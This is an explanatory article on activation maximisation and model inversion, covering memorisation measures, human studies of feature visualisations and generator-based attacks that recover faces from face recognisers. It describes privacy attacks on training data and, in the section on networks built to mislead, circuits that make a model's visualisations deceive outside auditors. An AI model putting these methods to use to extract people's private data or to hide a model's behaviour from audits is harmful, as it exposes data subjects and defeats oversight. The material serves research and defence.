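# Model inversion and activation maximisation: what they reveal about the data a neural network has memorised

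## What do activation maximisation and model inversion compute?

Activation maximisation searches for an input, usually an image, that makes a chosen part of a trained neural network respond as strongly as possible. Model inversion uses a trained model to recover inputs or personal attributes that reveal something about the data behind it. Activation maximisation comes from research on interpreting networks and model inversion from research on privacy, but on images they run largely the same calculation. An image produced by either method may contain something from the training data, or only what the network treats as typical of a category.

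Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and used it to display what individual units in a network compute. Fang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), date model inversion to 2014, when Matt Fredrikson and co-workers inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that suggests doses of the blood thinner warfarin. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied model inversion to face recognition and used a person's name and access to the system to produce a recognisable picture of them.

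### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. For example, a face recogniser for 40 people, the size of the one Fredrikson and colleagues attacked, takes a black-and-white photograph stored as 10,304 brightness values, one for each pixel. The network passes these values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer produces 40 raw scores, called logits, one per person. A final function, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. With three people and logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The outputs of softmax are the network's confidences, and the label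 with the highest confidence is its answer.

Training sets the weights. The training program feeds in a labelled photograph and computes the loss, a measure of error that is commonly minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives how fast the loss would change if each weight changed. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps as it goes through the photographs many times.

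Model inversion keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input image. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient for training, can also compute the input gradient. For each pixel, this gradient measures how fast a chosen output would rise if that pixel became brighter. Starting from random noise or a blank image, one adds a small multiple of the input gradient to the pixels, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats until the output stops rising. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe this procedure as closely related to training, but with the input updated instead of the parameters.

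### The shared objective

A single formula covers both methods:

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is a candidate input and a(x) is the response to maximise: the activation of a single unit, of a group of units, or of the output for one class. R(x) is a penalty that grows as x becomes less realistic. It introduces a prior, which is outside knowledge about faces or photographs in general. λ sets the penalty's weight. "Argmax" means the input that makes the bracketed expression as large as possible, and x* is that input.

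Papers write this objective differently. Erhan and colleagues used no penalty and instead fixed the overall magnitude of x, so the search couldn't raise the activation just by making every pixel more extreme. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, minimise L(f(x), y) + λR(x), where f(x) is the model's output and L measures its distance from the target label y; setting a(x) to −L gives the formula above. The face attack of 2015 minimises one minus the confidence for the target person, plus a term for anything else the attacker knows. Because the one is constant, this is the same as maximising the confidence minus that term. The attack also denoises and sharpens the image between steps on the more complex of its networks.

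The simplest case can be solved by hand. Suppose the response is a weighted sum of the pixels, a(x) = w·x, and the penalty is the squared magnitude of x, multiplied by λ. The gradient of a(x) − λ‖x‖² is w − 2λx, which is zero at x* = w/(2λ). The "recovered image" is then the weights, rescaled and laid out as a picture. Erhan and colleagues make the same observation about units in the first layer of a network. Deeper layers have no such formula, and the search may stop at an input that gives a better result only than inputs close to it. How much this matters seems to depend on the network. In the small networks that Erhan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. Wen, Liu and colleagues write in *SoK*, a review of attacks that reconstruct training data, that the quality of the 2015 face attack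 depends heavily on the starting point.

The choice of a(x) also affects what the image can show. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made to maximise the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably also activate the "impala" unit strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Maximising the softmax confidence avoids this, because it rises both when the target's logit rises and when the competing logits fall. For a face recogniser, however, this produces an image of whatever separates one person from the other 39, which may not be a good portrait.

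The methods differ mainly in purpose, and so in what counts as success. Erhan and colleagues wanted to characterise a unit, so they asked whether the search gave consistent patterns, whether each pattern excited its own unit more than others, and whether a person could interpret the result. They did not require pixel values to stay within the range found in the data, because imposing that range on the digits made the pictures worse. For Fredrikson and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the recovered picture lets the attacker pick the victim out of a set of faces. Zhou and colleagues define the aim as minimising the distance between the recovered data and the real training data, which the attacker never sees and which is used only for the final evaluation. An image can therefore succeed as a visualisation but fail as an attack. The computations are similar enough that Wen and colleagues include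 DeepDream, which was designed for interpreting networks, among the ten reconstruction attacks they test.

A high activation alone serves neither purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives it a wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues recall a photograph of a school bus that a network labelled "ostrich" after such a change, and they note that activation maximisation easily produces adversarial examples when it starts from a real image. When it starts from noise and has no penalty term, it tends to produce unrecognisable patterns that the network still labels confidently. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy when every input is changed in the most harmful way within a small, fixed limit. An ordinary classifier can be very accurate on unaltered photographs but have very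 little robustness, in which case a confident output is weak evidence that x* resembles a member of the class.

### What an attacker can learn, and with what access

Privacy attacks can extract four kinds of information about training data, and some kinds reveal much more than others.

The least detailed is *membership*: whether a given record was in the training set. The attacker already has the record and wants a yes or no, which can be damaging enough if the dataset consists of, say, patients with one disease. Wen and colleagues call this a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem. The contrast is a large one. If each of the 10,304 pixels in the face example can take 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits, so nobody can try them all and ask about the membership of each. (The usual abbreviation for membership inference attacks, MIA, also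 serves in much of the literature for model inversion attacks, which has caused some confusion.)

A *missing attribute* is one unknown fact about a person whose other details the attacker knows. In the 2014 warfarin attack, it was a genetic marker. The attacker knows a patient's demographic details, medical history and dose, and runs the model with each possible marker in turn. The attacker then scores each candidate by how close the predicted dose is to the real one and how common the marker is, and guesses the one with the best score. This needs no gradient because there are only a few values to try. If the marker affects the dose in everybody, a model trained on other patients would support much the same guess, so a correct guess may not depend on that patient's data being in the training set. Comparing results for people inside and outside the training set helps to show whether it does.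 Fredrikson and colleagues did this in 2015 with decision trees trained on survey answers. Their strongest attack produced no false positives for people in the training data and was significantly less precise for everyone else, so in that case the model did leak information about the people it was trained on.

A *class-representative input* is a synthetic input that is typical of a class according to the model, and it need not match any training example. An *exact reconstruction* recovers a particular training example closely enough for someone to match it to the original. Surveys disagree about whether model inversion produces the first or the second. Fang and colleagues write that it lets an adversary fully reconstruct the training samples. Zhou and colleagues more carefully say that it usually yields representative examples, attributes or a subset of the data, and they classify the output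 of the 2015 face attack as a class-representative image. Wen and colleagues report that some researchers think inversion can do no better than one representative per class, but they also describe a method that provably recovers training examples from the weights under certain assumptions about the network and its training. Full reconstruction is therefore a better description of the field's goal than of its typical result.

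An attacker's success also depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the input gradient directly. Publishing a model's weights gives this access to everyone who downloads them. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the replies, which may be a full list of confidences, only the winning label, or sometimes an internal representation that the service deliberately exposes. Given confidences, an attacker can estimate the input gradient by changing one pixel slightly, querying again and measuring the difference. Repeating this for every pixel of the 10,304-pixel faces takes more than ten thousand queries for a single step, so black-box attacks use more efficient estimates or other kinds of search.

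Wen and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the data as well as by access to the model. The attacker may know nothing about the private data, have a similar dataset, or have samples from the same distribution. Public photographs of other people's faces can supply a strong prior R(x), but the stronger the prior, the harder it is to tell which parts of a realistic picture came from the target model.

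### Three senses of "memorised"

In everyday speech, memorising a photograph means being able to reproduce it. Machine learning researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

A model may get an example right *only because it was trained on that example*. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a score:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h is trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h is trained on S without example i]

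A is the training algorithm, S is the training set, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of example i, and h is the network produced by one training run. The score uses probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the initial weights. If the example is an odd photograph of a dog, taken from behind, and 98 of 100 networks trained with it label it correctly, compared with 18 of 100 trained without it, the score is 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, the figures might be 99 and 97, giving a score of 0.02. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5.

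Feldman argues that accurate learning requires some memorisation. Many datasets contain rare sub-types with a single example each, and an algorithm cannot tell from one example whether it belongs to a real sub-type or is an outlier or labelling mistake. If the algorithm does not fit such examples, it will fail on future members of the real sub-types. In a worked case with 50,000 samples and 50,000 sub-types of very unequal frequency, about 17 per cent of the samples are the only one of their sub-type, and an algorithm that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

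Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, then measured the memorisation score on real data. Retraining a network many times without each image in turn would have taken too much computation, so they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32 per cent of the images scored 0.3 or more. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety.

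The score has two limits that matter for privacy. It describes a training algorithm and a dataset over many runs, so nobody can compute it from a single released network. Because networks fit nearly all their training examples, the first probability is usually close to one, so the score mainly measures how hard an example is to predict from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang note that it typically equals one minus a separate measure of how regular an example is.

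The score is also about labels, while inversion is meant to recover pixels. In another sense of the word, an example is "memorised" if *the weights determine it*, so that someone with the weights and unlimited computing power could work out what the example was. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) uses the word in roughly this way, to mean that training examples are stored, usually in part, in a model's parameters. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) cites a more mathematical version from Brown and colleagues (2021), who measure the information a model carries about its training sample beyond what is true of the wider population.

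Two artificial cases show that Feldman's score does not measure whether a photograph can be rebuilt from a model. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps every training photograph and gives a new one the label of the most similar. It stores an ordinary dog picture in full, but the score for that picture is near zero because other dog pictures would have given it the same label. A program that kept only the label and a short numerical fingerprint of each odd photograph would have a score near one on those photographs, although no one could rebuild them from the fingerprints.

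Real networks lie somewhere between these two cases, and *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about where. They gave each ImageNet training image an extra, random label and trained one added layer to predict it from the network's last internal representation, while the network learned only the true labels. The added layer got about 70 per cent of the random labels right, but it could not learn them when the network's own weights were still random. Training had evidently made individual images distinguishable inside the network, which is more than their true labels required, though telling images apart takes far less information than storing them.

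In the remaining sense, *the model can be made to output the example*. This applies to generative models, which produce text or images. A classifier outputs only scores, so someone has to run a separate search to get a picture from it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites studies in which language models and image generators reproduced personal or proprietary information from their training data. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* treats storage in the parameters as necessary but not sufficient for such effects, so failing to extract an example does not prove that the weights lack it. The paper also cites a finding by Ghosh and colleagues (2025) that measures of memorisation often disagree.

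### One label, three kinds of class

How much a class-representative input reveals about the training data depends on the class. In a face recogniser, a label may stand for one person with a single training photograph. Feldman's memorisation score for that photograph is close to one, because without it the network would have no examples of the label. Everything the network learned about the person came from that photograph, so an input typical of the class may also be a copy of it. But the network only had to distinguish this person from the others, and a pair of glasses or a patch of noise could be enough to maximise the output.

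A person may instead have several photographs in the training data. The dataset in the 2015 face attack had seven training images for each of its 40 people. If we remove one, the network may well still learn to recognise it from the other six, in which case its memorisation score is low. A search on that person's label could return a face that matches none of the seven images but that a friend would still recognise. This would reveal the person's appearance without reproducing a photograph, so a definition of privacy that covers only copied records would not count it as a leak.

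For a class such as "dog", where the model was trained on many photographs of different dogs, the same search might return fur, a muzzle and drooping ears. An observer would learn only what dogs generally look like, which is not private information. The result would expose something about the people who supplied the data only if it matched a particular photograph.

The objective is the same in all three cases, and a(x) can be equally high in each, so no one can tell from the activation which case applies. To find out, they need to know how many people and photographs the label covered, and to compare the recovered picture with those photographs.

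## Do the images made by activation maximisation explain a network?

Images made by activation maximisation help people predict how a network will respond to photographs, but only to a limited extent. When researchers compared them with ordinary photographs that activate the same part of the network, the photographs helped about as much or more. The images also depend on the settings used to make them, and someone who controls a network can change what its images show almost at will.

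Researchers who use these images to explain a network usually call them feature visualisations. Most of the work concerns convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. One filter's output at all positions is a "channel", which researchers often treat as a single unit.

### Why the plain search produces noise

As a formula, one step of the search is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a/∂xₜ

where xₜ is the image after t steps, ∂a/∂xₜ is the input gradient at that image, and ε is a small step size. The search stops after a fixed number of steps or once the activation passes a threshold. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 steps throughout.

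Without a penalty, activation maximisation usually produces one of the unrecognisable patterns mentioned in the previous section. Nguyen and colleagues show one for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early image classifier AlexNet. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) cites similar images that networks labelled as particular objects with 99.99 per cent confidence.

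A rough calculation shows how this can happen. CaffeNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. Suppose the gradient for each number has an average size of 0.01, and the search moves every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation. Each change is too small to see and adds only about 0.0001 to the activation, but together they add about 15, which is a lot for a logit. Nothing in the objective requires neighbouring pixels to move together, so the result need not contain any edges or shapes. Zhu and Cangelosi add that the gradient often has large high-frequency components, which are patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, which are broad, gradual changes in brightness.

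The noise does excite the unit, so it is not necessarily an error in the search. Zhu and Cangelosi also point to evidence that networks can classify new data well using high-frequency patterns that people cannot recognise. Removing such patterns makes the image easier to read but may also remove something the network uses.

### What each remedy does

The simplest remedy is a penalty on the squared magnitude of the image. At each step it shrinks all pixel values slightly towards zero, which prevents extreme colours but treats each pixel separately. A total variation penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smoother images. Blurring the image slightly before each step has a similar effect.

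Smoothing also blurs the edges of real objects, because they are high-frequency patterns too. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to reduce this blurring. One is to smooth the image with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges. The other is to smooth the gradient instead of the image, so that a sharp detail can still build up if the gradient reinforces it over many steps.

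Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The search then has to find an image with a high average activation across these versions. Moving an image by one pixel hardly changes the outline of an animal, but it turns a fine checkerboard into its own negative, so a checkerboard is unlikely to excite the unit in every position.

These methods improve local texture more than overall structure. Nguyen and colleagues report that images for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. We can't tell from the image alone whether the network learned to detect only shiny green skin, or whether it learned the whole shape and the search added more skin because that was an easier way to raise the activation.

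In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues made the search adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, and the Fourier transform gives each wave's magnitude and its phase, which determines where the crests fall. Their method scales the waves so that each step changes the broad ones more than the fine ones. The search can still reach any image, but it tends to build large shapes first.

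This method, combined with about a dozen kinds of random transformation, worked on networks of the VGG generation, from the mid-2010s, but it does much worse on newer ones. Fel and colleagues used it to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. On average, the images had much more high-frequency content than real photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes the limited adoption of feature visualisation partly to this dependence on tricks that do not carry over to deeper networks.

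Nguyen and colleagues introduced a much stronger constraint in 2016. They trained a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image, to produce pictures that look like ImageNet photographs. They then searched for the list h that maximises a(G(h)), where G(h) is the generator's picture. The gradient passes back through the target network and then the generator, and changing one number in h changes many pixels together. The resulting images have natural colours and whole objects, but the team found them limited in variety and similar to the real photographs that most strongly activate each unit. Later attacks on face recognisers use generators in much the same way.

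Fel and colleagues wanted to make clear images from modern networks without a generator. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of each wave that makes up the image at its average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases. They chose this split because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The constraint prevents an excess of fine noise, so MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. To compare the methods, they made images for 500 classes and gave them to six other classifiers. For images made from a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, the other classifiers gave the intended label to 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images and 20 to 64 per cent of the images made by the 2017 method.

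### Does a detail come from the network or the prior?

All of these remedies add a prior, so a clearer picture is also a less certain guide to the network.

The linear unit from the previous section shows the problem exactly. Suppose again that a(x) = w·x, but that the penalty is now λ‖x − μ‖², where μ is an average photograph. The best image is then

x* = μ + w/(2λ)

The picture is the average photograph, μ, plus a contribution from the network's weights. Doubling λ halves the network's contribution without changing μ. Anyone who knows μ can subtract it. When the prior is a generator, there is no single average image to subtract, because the generator shapes the picture differently for every h. Fel and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from the network's.

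MACO's prior is weaker but still affects the images. In a test on another vision transformer, the full method reached an average logit of 5.1. When the researchers removed the cropping, the noise and a mask applied afterwards, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images became less like real members of the class. The most realistic image therefore has a much lower logit than the maximum. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a useful picture of what a network has learned, including accidental cues, may need to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs. Such a picture would score worse on their own quality measures.

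An experiment can sometimes separate what the network contributes to an image from what the generator contributes. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then made images for it with their general-purpose generator. The images had the swapped colours, which must have come from the network being studied. The test works because the experimenters knew what they had changed. It is less useful for an unexpected detail, such as an object in the background, because nobody has an altered network to compare.

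### Can people predict a network from its images?

A picture may look convincing without explaining much about a network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using a task with a correct answer. Each participant saw nine images that strongly excite a unit in Inception V1, a convolutional classifier also called GoogLeNet, and nine that excite it very little. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would excite the unit more. Someone guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

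The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82 per cent of the time when the examples were images made by the 2017 method and 92 per cent of the time when they were photographs from ImageNet. With photographs, they were also more confident and almost four seconds faster on correct answers. With no examples, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment, 23 people again did better with photographs, and there was no significant difference between experts and lay people. It also made little difference whether the researchers used randomly chosen units or ones picked out as easy to interpret.

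One might object that the comparison favours photographs, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural inputs, which is a reasonable answer if the goal is prediction. But supporters of synthetic images also claim that they show what causes a response. Photographs of a bird on a branch may not show whether a unit is responding to the bird or the branch, whereas a synthetic image should contain only the cause.

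Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly excite a unit and made two copies of each, one with a plain square placed where it reduced the activation most and the other with the square where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more. Someone who knows which part of the photograph excites the unit should find this easy.

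The study recruited 323 people online, with 50 in each of the five main conditions. Those who saw no example images were right 60 per cent of the time. Synthetic images raised this to about 67 per cent, but so did photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gives the right answer 63 per cent of the time, without any examples. The synthetic images therefore gave some causal information, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that they gave more than photographs did.

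Both studies used a single network, which was already several years old. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task on nine networks to find out whether larger models or more training data make units easier to understand. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

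Neither kind of scale helped. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time on every network, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The researchers did not make synthetic images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. On the other networks, synthetic images were less useful than photographs. They helped more on a network trained to resist adversarial changes than on its ordinary version, but still less than photographs did.

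In the same study, the researchers also ran a harder version of the task for two of the networks. In the standard version, one of the two test photographs is among those in ImageNet that activate the unit most, and the other is among those that activate it least. For the harder version, the researchers chose test photographs with slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic examples and also fell sharply with photographic ones. This seems to me the most damaging of the human results for both kinds of example, because most photographs that a network processes produce activations far from either extreme.

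Better images may help somewhat. Fel and colleagues ran a version of the covering task with 174 people, using output units from a vision transformer and two convolutional networks. Participants who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw images made by the 2017 method, who did not do significantly better than those who saw no images. The experiment did not include photographs, so it does not show whether MACO images help as much as photographs do. The vision transformer was significantly harder for participants to interpret than either convolutional network.

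### Networks built to mislead

Nobody had altered the networks discussed so far to deceive an observer. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to their behaviour on photographs.

Their first method relies on the fact that a search image looks unlike a photograph at every stage, from the initial noise to the final picture. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for search images. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D responds to doughnuts. The researchers added a new unit, A, which works in effect as follows:

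A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a search image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit detects feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. By repeating the circuit across the last layer of Inception V1, Geirhos and colleagues could make every class's visualisation show another class, or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, because E was occasionally wrong.

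The second method needs no such classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added extra units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the highest value seen on photographs. Once a search passes that value, the extra units control the image it produces. In one layer of a ResNet, the search produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units, and the network's accuracy did not change.

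Using photographs instead would not remove the risk. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, manipulated the list of dataset images that most excite each unit. They fine-tuned a trained network to keep its outputs close to the original ones while pushing the activations of the current top images towards zero. In one layer of AlexNet, this replaced all the top images in the examples they show and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They also designed measures to check whether a unit's old role had moved to another unit.

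Both attacks require control over the network before the observer receives it. This is unlikely when researchers study a network they trained themselves, but it is a serious concern when a company supplies the model for an outside audit and has something to hide. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is not reliable enough for such audits.

### What a maximum leaves out

Even without manipulation, a synthetic image may excite a unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an ordinary Inception V1. For each class, they measured how similar the activations for the synthetic image were to those for photographs in every layer. They set the scale so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

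The score was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where photographs of cats had about as much in common with a synthetic cat as with photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers take this as evidence that the images do not explain how networks process natural input. Their experiment covers only one network, one visualisation method and output units, so I would draw a narrower conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat also has different textures from a photograph of one. The difference in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, since units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

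Geirhos and colleagues also prove a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's highest and lowest activations. In their setup, a person knows these two values and the inputs that produce them, and must predict the activation for some other input. A person who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range, and for neural networks in general, no strategy has a better guarantee. For any unit, there is another that has the same highest and lowest points but behaves differently enough elsewhere that the person must predict badly for at least one of the two.

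Two units that each take two pixels as input show why. The first computes 0.9 times the left pixel plus 0.1 times the right, and the second swaps these weights. Pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. But when only the left pixel is white, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

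A penalty on magnitude would distinguish these two units, because a linear unit's recovered image is proportional to its weights. The result therefore depends partly on what kind of maximum the search finds. Deep networks do not have this simple structure, and with or without a penalty, a single best image does not determine how they respond to other inputs. However, the theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and trained networks may behave much better than that. The 82 per cent accuracy in the first human study would be hard to explain if the images carried no information about ordinary photographs.

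### Images as a source of hypotheses

Most of these criticisms apply to using a visualisation as proof. Visualisations are easier to defend as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend feature visualisation for exploration but not for confirmation, and advise combining it with dataset examples, as Olah and co-workers had done before them.

Nguyen and colleagues synthesised short videos to excite the outputs of a network that recognises activities such as basketball. The videos looked like unrelated frames from a game, which suggested that the network did not use the order of events. The researchers then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network gave them much the same labels. This test, rather than the synthetic videos, is the reason to believe that the network ignores order. In another case, a unit seemed to detect television screens,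 but a synthetic image made for it suggested that it also detected people on television.

The search can also target a combination of units. Some units respond to several unrelated things, and networks can represent one concept across many units. Fel and colleagues therefore split the activations of a ResNet into combinations of units that tend to be active together, and used MACO to make an image for each combination. They showed these images beside patches of real photographs that excite the same combination, for comparison. The search requires only a response with a gradient, so it would also work for features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent activations as a sum of a few components. It would still be hard to tell how much of each image comes from the network and how much from the prior.

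Comparisons between architectures need similar care. Zhu and Cangelosi applied a Fourier method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For the "ladybug" class, all four networks produced images with red and black spots, but the transformer's were more diffuse. The researchers attribute the difference to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. The search method could also be responsible, since Fel and colleagues found that a similar method lets too much fine noise into images from transformers. A test with photographs or another prior would help decide between the two explanations.

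Synthetic images also have a practical advantage that the human studies do not measure. Activation maximisation needs only the network's weights, whereas finding the photographs that most excite a unit requires a large, suitable collection, and the training set may be private. The method is therefore useful to researchers who have a model but not its data, and it interests attackers for the same reason.

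## How do inversion attacks recover faces, and are they the right faces?

Inversion attacks on modern face recognisers search among realistic faces instead of all possible images, so the pictures nearly always look like somebody. In some experiments, many of them look like the person the attacker was after. Published success rates are a poor guide to how many do, because they usually depend on whether a second neural network recognises the target, and patterns that mislead the attacked network often mislead the second one.

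### From a name to a blurred portrait

Fredrikson and colleagues attacked three face recognisers that they had trained on the AT&T Face Database to identify 40 people. The three were a softmax classifier with a single layer of weights, a perceptron with 3,000 hidden units, and a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers first learn to repair corrupted images. The search often took as little as 1.4 seconds, but it took 10 to 20 minutes on the more complex networks.

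To test whether people could be recognised from the recovered images, Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a recovered image and tried to pick the person out of a line-up. With images from the softmax classifier, workers were right more than 80 per cent of the time on average, and the most skilled close to 95 per cent. They did worse with images from the other two networks, but still much better than guessing.

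The softmax classifier is simple enough to show where its pictures came from. Its logit for person k is a weighted sum of the pixels, wₖ·x, plus a constant. The input gradient of the logarithm of the confidence in person c is therefore

w_c − Σₖ pₖwₖ

where pₖ is the current confidence in person k. Each step adds the target's weights to the image and subtracts an average of everyone's weights. The weights themselves come from the photographs. Whenever training processes a photograph, it adds a multiple of that photograph to the weights of the person shown and subtracts smaller multiples from the weights of the other 39. If the weights start near zero, the recovered image is roughly a blend of training photographs, in which the target's own count positively and other people's mostly negatively. It is not surprising that such a blend resembles a blurred portrait of the target.

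The 2015 method fails on deep networks, where no single set of weights is a picture of a person. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three deep networks they had trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They introduced a measure called attack accuracy, which most later studies also use. It is the share of reconstructions that a second classifier, the evaluator, assigns to the targeted person. The 2015 method scored zero on all three networks. Its images were meaningless patterns, yet the target networks assigned them to the right people.

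Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of any constraint on the image and the many poor solutions where a search on a deep network can get stuck. Image size can't be the main reason, because their photographs were 64 by 64 pixels in colour, or 12,288 numbers, only slightly more than the 10,304 in the 2015 experiment.

### Searching among faces

Zhang and colleagues' solution was a two-stage attack that searches only among pictures a generator can produce, a restriction researchers had already used for feature visualisation.

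In the first stage, the attacker collects public photographs of other people and trains two networks against each other. The generator, G, turns lists of random numbers, z, into pictures. The discriminator, D, learns to score real photographs above these pictures, while the generator learns to make pictures that score well. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded the generator when different lists produced different responses inside the target network, because the attacker could not use that network to choose between faces that all produced the same response.

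In the second stage, the attacker keeps both networks fixed and looks for the best list of numbers:

z* = argmin_z [−λ log C(G(z)) − D(G(z))]

C(G(z)) is the target network's confidence that the picture shows the chosen person, and D(G(z)) is the discriminator's realism score. This is the objective from the first section, with G(z) in place of x and the discriminator supplying part of the prior. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 100, ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points, and kept the result with the highest confidence.

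Attack accuracy rose from zero to 28 per cent on VGG16, 44 per cent on ResNet-152 and 46 per cent on face.evoLVe, a network designed for face recognition. Random guessing among 1,000 people would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The evaluator ranked the right person among its top five for 53 to 76 per cent of the pictures.

The generator can also make faces without guidance from the target network, which shows what the prior contributes on its own. Those faces looked realistic but scored zero, so the information that raised the score must have come from the target network.

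The control is more revealing when the attacker already has part of a photograph. In one test, the attacker had a picture of the target with the centre of the face covered. The generator alone filled the gap well enough to score 34 per cent, because the visible parts narrow down who it could be. Using the target network as well raised the score to between 78 and 82 per cent. Someone who saw only the higher score would credit the network with information that was already in the photograph.

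The attack also recovered broad traits. Without a partial photograph, its reconstructions matched the target's sex in 74 per cent of cases, as judged by a separate classifier, compared with 51 per cent for the generator alone. For glasses, the figures were 90 and 78 per cent. A reconstruction can therefore show some of a person's traits correctly without being a good likeness.

The attack needs few public photographs, but it works better when they resemble the private ones. In a version that scored 78 per cent on VGG16, cutting the public data from 1,000 people to 100 lowered the score only to 72 per cent. Switching to another collection of faces, with more sunglasses, lowered it to 48 per cent. Aligning and cropping the new photographs raised it to 67 per cent.

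Accuracy below 50 per cent could mean that deep networks retain little about individual people or that the attacks were poorly designed. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* argues for the second explanation. Its attack, KED-MI, trains the discriminator to predict the target network's labels as well as to detect fakes, which adapts the generator more closely to that network.

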